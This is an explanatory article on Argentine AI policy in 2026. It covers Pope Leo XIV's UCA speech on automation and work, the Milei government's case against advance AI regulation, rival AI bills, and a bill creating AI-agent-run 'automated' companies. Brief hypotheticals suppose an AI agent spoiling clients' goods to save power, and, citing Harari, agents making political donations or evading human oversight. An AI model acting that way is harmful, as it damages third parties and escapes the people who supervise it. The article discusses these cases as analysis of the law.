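The people who do not wait for the state also want land, housing and work as a matter of justice, and Leo endorsed that demand. Moreno stresses that Leo valued the state's involvement in pursuit of the common good. So Leo was not recommending self-help as a replacement for public policy, although a minister of deregulation could gladly quote the part about not waiting for the state.

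### The passage on technology

According to NoticiasNet, Leo moved on to technology after the passage on unions. He made three statements:

1. AI and deregulated automation can put a great many jobs at risk and become a real threat to integral human development, the Catholic term for the development of the whole person and of every person.
2. Technology must always be subordinate to ethics, and "el algoritmo no puede sustituir el discernimiento humano" (the algorithm cannot replace human discernment). Nor can it replace the intrinsic value of a worker's presence and effort.
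3. Public authorities must see to it that "this does not happen". Governments have an irreplaceable part to play in promoting stable policies that favor full employment and social inclusion.

The second statement is doubtful as a description of what computers can do, since AI systems already make many decisions that used to require a person's judgment, and often make them well. It is more convincing as a claim about what people should allow. A hospital could use software to decide which patients to discharge, and the software might be right more often than a tired doctor. Leo would still say that a person has to consider the decision and answer for it, as he argued at greater length in May and October.

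The Spanish sentence includes the word *presencialidad*, which refers to being there in person. Patients value a night nurse's presence, for example, as well as her monitoring of their pulse. Leo's English post on X, as quoted in Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers’ Dignity* (2026), shortened the sentence to "human discernment or a worker's value", leaving out the reference to presence. His point is much weaker for work in which presence matters little, such as processing invoices.

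### Did Leo ask for AI regulation at UCA?

Several headlines suggested that Pope Leo XIV had called for AI regulation, or at least had blamed the lack of it. *El papa advierte que la inteligencia artificial desregulada puede poner en riesgo* (2026), from Peru's Gestión, described AI as "deregulated", and Open Magazine's headline described it as "unregulated". But Vatican News quotes the phrase as "la inteligencia artificial y la automatización desregulada", with a singular adjective after "automation". In Spanish, an adjective that describes two nouns joined by "and" would normally be plural, *desreguladas*, so the natural translation is "artificial intelligence and deregulated automation".

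| Report | What the lack of regulation refers to |
|---|---|
| El Pregonero, quoting the speech | Automation |
| Open Magazine, in its account of the X post | Automation |
| Open Magazine, in its headline | AI |
| Gestión, in its headline | AI |
| NoticiasNet, in its text | Automation, or AI and automation together |

The grammar is not conclusive, because speakers sometimes use a singular adjective for two things they think of as one, and Leo may well have meant both. The adjective also matters because Argentina has a ministry of deregulation. Strictly, to deregulate is to remove existing rules, and Argentina had few rules specific to AI. It did have labor laws to loosen, so "deregulated automation" could mean automation in a country that has loosened its protection of workers. The sentence would then be a comment on labor policy as much as on technology.

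Leo's third statement comes closest to a request. In it he gives governments an aim but does not specify how to achieve it. If a supermarket chain replaced most of its cashiers with machines, for example, a government could require a plan for the cashiers before the change, pay for their retraining, or cut payroll taxes so that other firms hire them. All three could be part of a full-employment policy, but only the first regulates how a company introduces the technology. Leo also said that the economy, the market and the state should work together in a fair redistribution of opportunities, which rules out leaving the matter entirely to the market.

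In the UCA speech, Leo warned about automation and told governments to protect employment, but he did not ask for an AI law, a regulator or a licence. Since he called deregulated automation dangerous, it is reasonable to infer that he thinks some regulation would make it less so. He had already made explicit requests, for legislation when he spoke to Catholic legislators in August, as Redes Cristianas reported, and for independent oversight in October. Those requests are better evidence of his support for AI regulation than the UCA speech.

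### The government's response

The government stayed courteous to the end of the visit, and an AFP photograph in Perfil shows Milei seeing Leo off. Perfil and NoticiasNet report no reply from Milei, Sturzenegger or any other cabinet member to what Leo said about AI or labor in his UCA speech, and neither quotes a senator from the governing bloc. Both published on the day of the speech, so their reports don't cover any replies made later in the week.

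The government had political reasons to avoid a quarrel, and Leo's speech also made it easy to stay silent. NoticiasNet's account of the speech includes no criticism of a named minister and no reference to the company bill, so the government had no specific charge to rebut. Ministers who followed the line Pettovello took before the visit could treat everything Leo said as general teaching for the whole world. Much of it was, although he was addressing Argentines and spoke about the country's own *cartoneros*.

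The government's silence shows neither agreement with the Pope's argument nor rejection of it, and a polite farewell does not change Milei's policy on AI. The hardest point in the speech for Milei to answer was that access to work is a test of an economic model. The obvious reply is that investment and growth will create more jobs than AI destroys, which would meet Leo's test if those jobs appear.

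Open Magazine interprets the warning about AI as directed at Milei and Argentina's political leadership. But Leo gave the warning at a university, to workers, employers and academics, and the magazine quotes it from X, where he was writing for readers everywhere. The sentence about public authorities applies equally to the governments of Argentina, Uruguay and Peru, the three countries on his trip.

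### What unions, employers and the opposition could take from it

The audience interrupted Leo with applause almost twenty times. According to Perfil, his remarks on Catholic social teaching, unions and AI at work were among those with the greatest impact, and his mention of Francis also drew louder applause. This shows that concern about AI extended beyond specialists. The applause is weak evidence of any one group's views, however, because it is unclear who was clapping at each point, including whether employers applauded the remarks on unions.

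Unions, employers and the opposition could each find support in the Pope's remarks, along with a demand they might not welcome. He called unions indispensable but asked them to organize people who pay no dues. He praised employers for the risks they take but warned against judging a company only by its profit. His defense of social justice and the state's role was the most useful part for the opposition, and Diario Junio soon wrote that the speech's principles contrast with much of Milei's economic policy. Opposition politicians would find it harder to use his call for Argentines to overcome their divisions, since quoting the Pope against the president adds to them.

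The government could have quoted Leo too. In a confident reply, it might have welcomed his praise of entrepreneurs and argued that deregulation is the best way to achieve full employment. Milei and Sturzenegger had already made much of that argument about AI before Leo arrived.

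## The government's argument against regulating AI in advance

Milei and Sturzenegger have argued since early 2025 that states should leave AI alone until something goes wrong. They have made the case piecemeal, to different audiences. Milei mostly makes the economic argument, while Sturzenegger talks more about how regulators and politicians behave and more readily admits that AI will cause harm.

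### The speeches and their dates

Sturzenegger presented an early version of this argument in February 2025, at a forum on emerging markets in Saudi Arabia. According to El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, he expected "nasty things" to happen with AI and feared that governments would then try to regulate everything. The newspaper also reports that he said on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that his only task at the moment was to make sure no AI law appeared.

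On 10 March 2026 Milei explained his economics at length to a business audience in New York, in a speech transcribed as *Palabras del Presidente de la Nación Javier Milei* (2026). He and Sturzenegger made a similar case in a column for The Economist, which a Russian website reposted as *It's the regulators who need to be tamed, not big business*. The repost is undated, but the news items beside it suggest the column had appeared by late May. In their June article for the Financial Times, quoted in the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina*, they promised to spare AI "premature and poorly understood regulation".

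Milei addressed the UN General Assembly on 23 September, according to Gallardo's *El discurso completo de Javier Milei en la Asamblea General*. The day before, Arbia (2026), in *Los 3 ejes de los discursos de Milei en Nueva York*, had expected him to warn about AI's progress. Milei instead promised not to regulate AI in advance and offered tax benefits and limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents, according to CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026). "Prudence does not mean fear", he said, as quoted in Política Argentina's *Milei desafió las regulaciones sobre IA* (2026). The UN was debating AI's risks and possible safety mechanisms at the time, as Perfil reported in *Milei cuestionó los controles a la IA* (2026).

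His speech at a Fundación Federalismo y Libertad event, also in New York, probably came within a day or two. It is probably the speech reported in Política Argentina's *Milei mezcló a Astroboy y Terminator con cultura oriental y occidental* (2026), in which Milei said the West frightens people with the Terminator to subject them to Big Brother. He preferred what he called the Eastern view, in which robots such as the cartoon hero Astroboy are good.

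Milei stated the doctrine most plainly in his speech to the US Chamber of Commerce, in which he ruled out *ex ante* rules. The date of this speech is harder to establish than those of his other statements, but he had given it by 2 November, when Lejtman quoted it.

### The argument in outline

Put together, the speeches and articles contain four main premises:

1. Regulators do not know beforehand which harms a new technology will cause.
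2. Early rules protect established companies, which can afford to comply with them.
3. Dominant companies may drive growth, so governments should not stop them from emerging.
4. Past technologies created more work than they destroyed.

Milei and Sturzenegger conclude that a government should wait for actual problems and respond to those.

Milei also has a moral objection to regulation, which does not depend on the economic argument. In his March speech he ranked justice above efficiency and described taxes and regulations as the two ways of attacking private property. Evidence that an AI rule saved lives at low cost might therefore not persuade him, but it should matter to anyone who accepts the argument on economic grounds.

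### What regulators can know beforehand

In Davos, Sturzenegger said that most regulators are very imaginative about the terrible things that would happen if people were free. Joel Kaplan, head of global affairs at Meta, agreed and criticized the European Union for regulating AI on the basis of imagined harms. The EU's record gives them some support, because the European Commission's first draft of its AI law, in 2021, had almost nothing on general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for them later.

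Uncertainty about which harms AI will cause does not mean that they will be small. Critics of waiting to regulate usually argue that some harms are hard to deal with afterwards.

Sturzenegger responds to concerns about irreversible harms, such as a death or the leak of a psychiatric record, by arguing that societies should take more risks. He says too much regulation could delay AI's benefits, particularly for emerging economies. This is a reasonable argument for accepting some accidents, but it is less convincing when the accidents harm people other than those who benefit.

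Other harms are spread so thinly that nobody sues. If a faulty pricing program overcharges two million customers by 500 pesos each, they lose a billion pesos in total, but no customer has a reason to hire a lawyer. Milei and Sturzenegger partly address this problem in their Economist column, arguing that once a side effect becomes valuable enough, property rights tend to emerge and people trade. Their example is Beeflow, an Argentine company that conditions bees to visit the blossoms of a particular crop and sells pollination to fruit growers. The growers know they need bees and can find a supplier, but customers who have not noticed an overcharge cannot bargain with anyone.

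The company may also hold all the evidence. A person who suspects that an algorithm has treated her unfairly usually cannot see the model, its data or its logs. Neither man addressed this problem in Davos or in The Economist. Argentine consumer law offers some help.

Sturzenegger's favorite illustration is what he calls the "Baltimore effect". When his ministry was deregulating Argentine shipping, opponents pointed to the container ship that had brought down a bridge in Baltimore and killed six people. He replied that the ship had lost electrical power and that regulation had nothing to do with it. In his view, something bad eventually happens in every industry, and politicians use it to justify rules that would not have prevented it.

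They often do, but Baltimore is an awkward example for him. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the bridge's owner had never assessed the risk of a collapse after a ship strike, and that an assessment would have shown a risk above the accepted threshold. The owner could therefore have known that the bridge was vulnerable without predicting the power failure.

The Baltimore effect is also a problem for the *ex post* doctrine, because if regulators know too little before an accident and politicians overreact after one, there may never be a good time to make a rule. Sturzenegger said in Saudi Arabia that governments should not restrict AI as soon as something happens, but in Davos he said that they should react once a problem appears. The two statements are compatible if he means that governments should find the cause first and keep the response proportionate. He has not said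 how much harm would be enough to justify a rule.

He conceded in Davos that Argentina will have to create a legal framework for who is responsible when a robot acts on its own. An *ex post* system needs such rules in place before an accident, because otherwise neither the victim nor the company knows who will have to pay.

### Who gains from early rules

Sturzenegger told the forum in Saudi Arabia that regulation benefits large companies first, because they can overcome barriers that stop small ones. Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If an impact assessment costs $100,000, it takes 10 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $1 million a year, and 0.001 percent of the revenue of one that earns $10 billion. In Davos, he said that most Argentine regulation came from interest groups that used the state to keep competitors out of their markets.

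Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting small companies or by applying the rules only to dangerous uses. Relying on lawsuits does not remove the advantage of size either, because one large damages award could bankrupt a start-up but barely affect Google. And if strict AI rules mainly helped big companies, Kaplan should have welcomed the European ones, although he may have thought they would cost Meta more than the protection was worth.

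Milei and Sturzenegger's more original proposal is to make regulators compete. A market would have a regulated and an unregulated segment, and customers would choose between them. People would pay for supervised companies if the regulator solved a real problem, and choose unsupervised ones if it only produced paperwork. They write that Argentina tried this with several financial instruments, and that the unregulated market thrived while fees in the regulated one fell.

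For some AI products this could work well. A translator could choose between a certified program and a cheaper uncertified one, and would bear the consequences. It works badly when the person at risk is not the customer, as when an employer uses software to screen job applicants.

The proposal also depends on a rule that applies in advance. The two men want to guarantee transparency, so that everyone knows which segment they are in. For AI, that would presumably mean a light requirement to tell people, before they buy a product, that nobody supervises it.

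### Dominant companies and growth

Milei's economics rests on increasing returns to scale, which means that output grows faster than the resources a company puts in, so each unit costs less to produce. AI fits this well because a model that costs $1 billion to train costs $100 per user with 10 million users, but only $1 per user with a billion. In his March speech, Milei said that politicians see a concentrated market and regulate it, which destroys the increasing returns and therefore growth, and he gave Europe as the example.

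The Economist column is more careful. It judges a market by whether competitors can enter, whatever share the leading company has. An airline that is alone on a route and charges exorbitant fares does no lasting damage if other airlines are allowed to fly there, because its profits will attract them. Nokia dominated mobile phones, then BlackBerry did, until the iPhone displaced both. The column accepts American antitrust law insofar as it targets practices that shut competitors out, but objects to European action against excessive prices.

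Milei had also written a paper with the economist Demian Reidel that defended monopolies' role in innovation. A critical column in the Buenos Aires Times (2026) traces the idea to the investor Peter Thiel and to Joseph Schumpeter, who described in 1942 how new technologies destroy old ones.

The argument's weak point is its condition about entry. Milei and Sturzenegger write that when newcomers are kept out, the cause is usually government licences, quotas and exclusive rights. In AI, the larger obstacles may be the cost of chips, access to data and the scarcity of specialists, which abolishing licences would not remove. The comparison with Nokia holds if newcomers keep catching up with the leading companies despite these obstacles, but it may not if a lead in AI helps a company build the next, better model.

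Much AI regulation has nothing to do with company size. The column's phrase "growth suicide" refers to regulating the industry to stop dominant players from emerging. Requiring companies to test a medical program, or to tell rejected applicants why the software rejected them, does not limit how large a company may become. Someone could accept everything Milei says about increasing returns and still support both requirements.

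### Jobs after earlier technologies

Sturzenegger is optimistic about employment. He told the Saudi forum that the share of Americans working in agriculture had fallen from almost 90 percent at the end of the 18th century to 1 percent today, without producing the hordes of unemployed peasants people once feared. He and Milei both use the example of candle makers, who had no reason to welcome Edison's light bulb.

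Milei acknowledged in March that technological progress is not a Pareto improvement, the economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. He proposes a flexible labor market in which people change jobs quickly, so that the harm is smaller and ends sooner.

The history is broadly right, but the move out of farming took about two centuries, and many families left when the children chose a different trade from their parents. Sturzenegger said in Davos that there may be no industrial jobs in 10 or 15 years, within the working life of someone who is 45 now.

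A second difficulty comes from the government's own hopes for AI. The Economist column predicts that AI will free the world from the limits of the human brain, as the Industrial Revolution freed it from the limits of muscle. When machines replaced muscle, people moved into work that needed a brain. If AI can do that work too, the farm workers' story is little guide to what work people would do next. The past does not guarantee new jobs, though some may still appear because people may prefer a human teacher or nurse.

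Sturzenegger seems partly aware of this. He told the same forum that governments should not be complacent and should rethink social policy, because nobody knows how AI will develop. But he also said in Davos that people displaced by AI will fight its introduction, and that governments must withstand them.

### Laws that already apply to AI

Sturzenegger said in Davos that Argentina has no rules specific to AI. Most of the country's general laws apply to a mistake whether a clerk or a program made it.

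| Law | What it offers a person whom AI has harmed |
|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Law (25.326) | Access to personal data, correction of errors, and a special lawsuit, *habeas data*, to enforce both |
| Consumer Protection Law (24.240) | Clear information, liability along the supply chain for defective products and services, and a duty on suppliers to produce the evidence they hold |
| Civil and Commercial Code | Compensation, without proof of fault if the activity was risky, and court orders to prevent foreseeable harm |
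| Anti-discrimination law (23.592) | An order to stop the discrimination, and compensation |

These laws already regulate partly in advance. The civil code lets a judge act before any damage occurs, and the data law obliges organizations to register their databases. *Régimen jurídico aplicable para el uso responsable de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a bill by the deputy Juan Fernando Brügge published by the Cámara de Diputados, notes that some machines, vehicles and instruments also need official authorization before anyone may sell or use them. That requirement still applies if the product contains AI. Milei's promise therefore concerns new rules for AI, and his government would have to repeal a good deal of older law to make the country's policy consistently *ex post*.

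Argentina also has official guidelines on AI. In 2023 the national government issued recommendations for trustworthy AI in the public sector, and in 2024 the data protection authority published a guide to responsible AI for public bodies and companies. Neither document carries penalties of its own.

### A refused loan

Suppose an electrician in Córdoba applies on her phone for a van loan, and the bank's software turns her down within seconds, although she has not missed a payment in years.

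She can first ask the bank and the credit bureau for the data they hold on her, and they have ten days to answer. If she finds a debt that belongs to someone with a similar name, they have five working days to correct it, and she can sue if they refuse. She may well get her loan within a month. In this version, *ex post* law works well, and an AI statute would add little.

Suppose the data is correct but the model marks down everyone from her neighborhood. Her file will probably not show this. The data protection law forbids courts and public administrations to judge a person's conduct solely by automated processing, but the ban does not cover private banks. Congress has also approved Convention 108+, a European data treaty that, according to Brügge's bill, includes a right to object to automated decisions. To use that right, she might first have to show that enough countries had ratified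 the treaty for it to take effect.

She could complain to the consumer authority or sue for discrimination, and a judge could make the bank produce its records. But she would need a reason to suspect the model, as well as a lawyer and a lot of patience. Even if she won, she would struggle to prove how much she had lost, because no bank has a general duty to lend. A consumer association could bring a collective case and compare thousands of applications, so it would have a better chance of finding the pattern.

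A supporter of Milei could tell her to try another bank, which is often good advice unless the others use the same scoring program.

### Rival bills in Congress

Several deputies want duties that would apply before the electrician opened the app. Brügge's bill and one by Marcela Pagano sort AI systems by risk, ban a few uses and put most obligations on high-risk systems. The Cámara de Diputados published Pagano's bill as *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Soberana*. Pagano entered Congress in 2023 on Milei's ticket and later broke with his bloc.

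| | Brügge | Pagano |
|---|---|---|
| Before a high-risk system is used | Public registration, with a human rights impact assessment | Registration and a conformity assessment |
| Oversight body | INTI, the existing institute of industrial technology, with an expert council | ANIA, a new agency with five directors |
| Rights of the person affected | An explanation, and review by a human being | A complaints channel and human review |
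| Civil liability | Compensation for a breach of the law, regardless of fault | Strict liability for high-risk systems, and access to technical information |
| Highest fine | 1,000 *argentinos oro*, worth about 7.3 kilograms of gold | 50 million inflation-indexed units or 4 percent of global turnover, whichever is greater |

Pagano's bill would mainly help the electrician get evidence. Companies would have to keep records of automated decisions for at least five years, and victims could obtain reasonable technical information, except trade secrets, to prove what caused the harm. Brügge's bill would entitle the electrician to know the main factors behind the refusal and how much the software contributed to it.

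Brügge tries to address the objection about small companies. His bill exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real conditions, and provides for standard forms, gradual deadlines and temporary exemptions. The duties for high-risk systems would begin two years after the law is published. Besides setting safety rules, Pagano's bill would create a public computing network, a national AI fund and several new crimes. One agency would both promote and police the industry, which could make it reluctant to punish companies it had helped.

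Both texts also contain drafting faults that Sturzenegger could cite. Pagano's article on risk levels cites Article 32 for the list of banned uses, but the list is in Article 33. Her text includes credit scoring among high-risk systems, but in a sentence that begins with systems used by public authorities, so a private bank could argue that the provision does not cover its credit scoring. Brügge's text covers access to private services "considered essential" but does not specify whether a loan is one. A committee could fix these faults quickly, but if it did not, courts might spend years resolving them.

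A third bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial Productiva*, would promote AI by giving companies a 25 percent tax credit for adopting it from Argentine suppliers. It would also set a target of 2,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, by the second year and 30,000 by the tenth. The bill imposes few duties on companies, but Milei could hardly call it free-market policy, since the state would plan the computing capacity and choose the strategic projects.

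None of the three has become law, and earlier attempts have a poor record. Granero (2024) lists proposals from 2023 for a federal AI council, for rules on AI in schools and for a new data protection law, the last from the previous government. An older article in El Cronista counted 19 AI bills in the Chamber of Deputies and reported that when two deputies organized a discussion of AI legislation, only two of their colleagues attended. Brügge's bill updates one he filed in 2024. A bill lapses unless one chamber passes it by the end of the parliamentary year after the one in which it was filed, so the new versions have until the end of the 2027 parliamentary year to get through one chamber. If both chambers passed one, Milei could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override him.

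## The bill for companies run by AI agents

Milei and Sturzenegger presented their new kind of company in a Financial Times article on 4 June 2026, a few days after the government sent its bill to Congress. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* lists three parts of their offer: AI would stay unregulated, companies run by AI agents or robots would get their own legal category, and taxes would be competitive. The bill deals only with the legal category, and its wording is more cautious than that of the Financial Times article.

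### The Dutch East India Company as a model

In the article, the two men wrote that the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602 to trade with Asia, introduced the world to limited liability and so made the Industrial Revolution possible. They argued that companies run by AI agents need the same legal framework. According to the Buenos Aires Times, they want Buenos Aires to become for AI what Amsterdam was for sailing ships, and they promise AI companies "the most attractive legal and fiscal environment".

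The comparison fits the largest AI companies best. Building a new AI model, like a voyage to Java, is expensive and risky and needs money from many strangers. The argument is weaker for the small companies that the bill would also cover, because someone who rents an AI agent for a few hundred dollars a month doesn't need to raise money from strangers.

The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) objects to using the Dutch East India Company as a model, because the company slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands for resisting its demand that they trade with nobody else. The massacre is a poor argument against limited liability itself, since the company also had soldiers and the right to wage war, which Milei is not proposing to grant. But the company also held a monopoly from the Dutch state, so it is an odd model for a free-market policy.

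When a company cannot or will not pay for the harm it does, the loss falls on the people it harmed, as it did in the Banda Islands. Merchants who lent the company money had chosen to deal with it and could charge interest for the risk, but the islanders had no such choice. Lawyers still distinguish between creditors who contract with a company and people it injures, and much of the dispute over the Argentine bill concerns the second group.

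### What the bill would create

Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), the government's text of 28 May, has 277 articles, most of them on ordinary matters such as mergers, accounts and shareholders' meetings.

Article 14 defines an automated company as a company of any type in the bill that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. The company must declare this in its bylaws and include the word *Automatizada* in its name. It is liable with its own assets for damage its AI systems cause to others.

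An automated company is therefore an ordinary company with a label. Article 14 gives it no privileges for having the label, and Article 102 lets the administrators of any company use AI to carry out operations or make decisions. A firm with 20 employees could leave most of its decisions to an agent without becoming an automated company. The bill's supporters and critics both tend to overstate how much Article 14 changes.

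Articles 258 to 265 create the decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO. Its members govern it through rules written into software, often on a blockchain, which is a shared digital ledger that no single member controls, and they can hold their shares as digital tokens. iProfesional's *Habilitarían empresas manejadas por inteligencia artificial y sin empleados* (2026) discusses AI-run companies and DAOs together, as much of the press does, but a company can be either one without being the other. For example, a hundred people who vote by token on how to invest a common fund could form a DAO without using AI, and a one-owner translation business could be an automated company without using a blockchain.

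### Founders, administrators and capital

Under Article 1, one or more persons may found a company. They can be human beings or legal persons, such as other companies. An AI system is neither, so it could not found an automated company or own shares in one.

PYMNTS reports that the new companies may have human shareholders but do not need them. This is true of direct shareholders, because a company can own another company, and Article 24 extends this to companies with a single owner. Shares can also be held by an association, which has members and officers but no owners. Someone tracing the ownership might have to go through several entities to find a human being, who might be an officer rather than an investor.

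The bill is less clear about whether a human must run the company. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that Sturzenegger's original text did not require a responsible person. But Article 88 assigns the administration of a company to one or more human or legal persons. If the administrator is a legal person, Article 92 requires it to appoint one human to do the job permanently. The company must register the administrators' appointment and, in the main company types, publish their names. Taken alone, these articles would give every automated company a human whom the public could identify.

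The uncertainty comes from the freedom the bill gives owners. Under Article 2, most of its rules are defaults that the bylaws can override, and in case of doubt a rule counts as a default. Owners have even more freedom in the *sociedad por acciones simplificada* (SAS), a simplified company that the registry must register within 24 hours. They design its governing bodies themselves, and under Article 257 human beings "may" represent it, whereas Article 260 requires human beings to represent a DAO.

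A founder who wanted no humans involved could therefore choose an SAS, write bylaws that put an AI agent in charge, and argue that every rule to the contrary was optional. A judge might well disagree, because Article 102 also preserves the administrators' duty to configure and supervise any AI they use, and a company without administrators would have nobody to do this. But the government could have avoided the argument by adding one sentence to Article 14.

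The capital rules are very permissive. Article 30 lets the owners decide how much capital the company has. They must pay in a quarter of any cash contribution when they found the company, unless the bylaws set a different share, and the registry accepts a sworn declaration as proof of payment. Article 14 adds no minimum capital, insurance or deposit for automated companies, even though nobody can yet predict with much confidence how often their agents will cause expensive accidents.

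### Whether the AI becomes a legal person

Press reports disagree about who would get legal personality. *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) describes a proposal for corporations operated by AI, but the title of the Harari column it covers refers to AI agents. Milei added to the confusion by writing that "giving legal personhood to AI agents" does not mean launching the Judgment Day of *Terminator*, as quoted in *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* (Buenos Aires Herald).

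The bill makes the company, not its AI agents, the legal person (Article 3) and treats the agents as things the company uses (Article 14). Milei's sentence about AI agents therefore misdescribes his own bill. An agent could not own the company's bank account, sue in its own name or keep a profit. If the owner replaced it with a competitor's model, the company would keep all its contracts and debts, and the old agent would have no claim to anything.

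The distinction matters most when something goes wrong, because a court can question a company's owners and administrators, but a free-standing AI would have none.

### Tax benefits

The articles on automated companies and DAOs contain no tax rate, exemption or credit. Milei and Sturzenegger would need another law to keep the promise of an attractive tax environment.

Argentina already has the RIGI, an incentive regime for large investments that Congress approved in 2024. It offers tax, customs and currency benefits with guaranteed stability, but the minimum investment is generally $200 million, which excludes nearly every start-up. The government has also proposed a "Super RIGI" in a separate bill. It hoped the lower house would pass that bill on 24 June, the same day a Senate committee took up the company reform, according to Política Argentina's *Larga jornada en el Congreso* (2026).

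An older law for the knowledge economy lowers taxes for software companies, among others. One of its main benefits is a credit based on the social security contributions that employers pay. An automated company with no employees would get little from that credit, but it would also pay no contributions. The existing tax system therefore favors replacing employees with software to some extent, whatever Congress decides about company law.

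### Who pays for a $1 million loss

Suppose Valeria founds an automated company with $10,000 (all figures here are invented) and appoints herself its only administrator. The company rents cold storage to cherry exporters, and an AI agent controls the temperature. One night the agent misreads a sensor and switches off the cooling to save electricity, spoiling $1 million worth of cherries. The company has its original $10,000 and no insurance.

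The exporters can claim the $10,000, which is one cent for every dollar they lost. What else they can recover depends mainly on whether Valeria was careless.

| Who might pay | Under the 1972 company law | Under the government's bill |
|---|---|---|
| The company | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Valeria as owner | Nothing more, unless she abused the company form | The same, but courts must apply the exception restrictively |
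| Valeria as administrator | The full loss, if she failed to act with the care of a good businessperson | The full loss, if she was at fault in configuring or supervising the agent |
| The supplier of the agent | Whatever the contract and the general law of liability allow | The same |

If Valeria had ignored three warnings about the sensor, she could lose her house under either law. If she had tested the system properly and nobody could have expected the failure, the exporters would bear $990,000 of the loss under either law, unless they could recover it from the supplier. Limited liability already exists in Argentina, so an ordinary company that used the same agent would leave the exporters with the same loss.

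The bill changes the exporters' chances of recovering damages more than the amount they could recover. Under Article 101, an administrator's liability is never strict, so the exporters would have to prove fault. The article also protects administrators from claims over business decisions made in good faith, with enough information and a proper procedure. Valeria might argue that her choice of this agent was such a decision. In an SAS, someone who represents the company but does not administer it would be liable for deliberate harm, abuse of powers or a breach of the law, the bylaws or instructions, but not for simple carelessness.

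Argentine lawyers have long argued that founding a company with far too little money for its business is itself an abuse of the company form, which could make the owners liable. The exporters' lawyer could try this argument against Valeria today. The bill would make the argument harder, because Article 30 lets owners choose any amount of capital and limits its function to measuring their rights and duties toward the company.

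Limited liability also affects what Valeria asks the agent to do. Suppose aggressive power cuts save $50,000 a year but carry a one in ten chance each year of a $1 million loss. The expected damage is $100,000 a year, twice the savings, so the cuts lose money overall. But if Valeria is careful enough to avoid personal liability and takes out the savings as they come in, she risks only her $10,000, an expected cost of $1,000 a year. On average, she gains $49,000 a year while the exporters lose $99,000.

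The owner of an ordinary cold store would have the same incentive, but the store would also have a night technician who might hear the compressors stop, refuse a foolish instruction or testify about it afterwards. Valeria can also copy her agent cheaply. She could found 50 such companies with $10,000 each, and if one failed, the other 49 would normally owe nothing.

Defenders of the bill can reply that the exporters are businesspeople who can read *Automatizada* in the company's name, look up its capital and refuse to store their cherries there unless it buys insurance. That is a good answer for the exporters, but it doesn't help the clinic next door, which signed no contract with the company and loses its vaccines because the agent's switching cuts off the power to the whole block.

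Compulsory insurance would help both the exporters and the clinic. An insurer that knew the odds would charge Valeria at least $100,000 a year to cover the risk, twice what the power cuts save her, so she would tell the agent to leave the cooling on. But some harmless small companies would also have to buy cover, and insurers might charge them a lot until they had seen enough AI accidents to set a fair price.

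### Harari's warning and Milei's reply

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, answered Milei in the Financial Times on 8 June. He had warned at Davos in January that governments might one day grant legal personality to AI models. The Buenos Aires daily La Nación (2026) quotes him expressing surprise that the day had come only four months later.

In a column republished in Ratopati's *AI Legal Personhood*, Harari writes that a non-human corporation with the rights of other companies could own property, hire workers, trade across borders, sue people and donate to politicians. The last example is plausible in Argentina, which has allowed companies to donate to election campaigns since 2019. An agent that had access to the company's money and was told to maximize profit might conclude that a donation was a good investment.

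Ordinary companies already do all of these things, and some of them behave badly. Harari's argument also depends on the claim that a company is harder to restrain when an AI is in charge. This claim has some merit, because the law controls companies partly by threatening the people who run them with fines, lost careers and prison, and these threats need not deter an AI agent. The Buenos Aires Herald summarizes his concern as being that such entities could evade human oversight.

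The bill partly answers this objection, since it keeps administrators and requires them to supervise the AI. Harari's warning would apply much more strongly to an SAS whose bylaws removed its administrators, if the courts allowed that. It also applies to companies whose administrators have stopped paying attention, which is likely to be common when an agent has worked well for years.

Milei replied on the day the column appeared and at greater length later in June. He argued that legal recognition would make AI-run companies easier to regulate, according to the Buenos Aires Herald. He is right that a company in a public register is easier to find than an anonymous program that trades through a cryptocurrency account. A registered company has a name, an address for legal notices and assets that a court can seize. People can also see from the word *Automatizada* what they are dealing with.

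But a register only makes regulation easier. Somebody still has to regulate, and Milei had promised in the same newspaper, four days before Harari's column, that his government would keep AI unregulated. His reply works better as an argument about lawsuits, because claimants need to know whom to sue even in a country with no AI rules.

### The case for the bill

The bill's defenders mostly argue that it would provide legal certainty. La Nación says the bill aims to protect a type of investment that generally operates in a legal gray area. Before the government had finished the bill, El Cronista noted that existing law does not address the use of AI tools. Diario Panorama's opinion piece *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* (2026) argues that the reform would adapt the law to new business models and make Argentina an attractive jurisdiction for the digital economy.

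The bill would modestly increase legal certainty for automated companies. An Argentine company can already use an AI agent to order supplies or answer customers, because nothing in company law forbids it. Articles 14 and 102 would confirm that the company pays for the agent's mistakes and that administrators cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software, which would help claimants at least as much as investors.

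The case is stronger for DAOs, groups that run a common fund through software. If a DAO has no recognized legal form, a court may treat its members as partners who owe its debts personally, and a bank may refuse to open an account for it. The bill would give DAOs a legal form and limit what their members can lose.

### Objections from lawyers and other experts

Experts quoted by EFE, the Spanish news agency, feared that Argentina would become a "laboratory of artificial impunity". The phrase is too strong, because the bill makes the company liable and preserves its administrators' liability. But it is a fair warning about companies like Valeria's if they have almost no assets and a careful administrator.

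The bill's text also bears on the three other objections that Muñoz recorded in June.

**State control.** Registries could not issue resolutions that restrict or add conditions to what the law allows. If the Buenos Aires registry noticed that dozens of automated companies with $100 in capital each were taking deposits from customers, it could not demand more capital from the next one. The state would permanently supervise only publicly traded corporations and those in fields where special laws require it. Authorities could inspect a DAO, but they would need a court order to examine any software protected as intellectual property or a trade secret, which may be the software that explains what went wrong.

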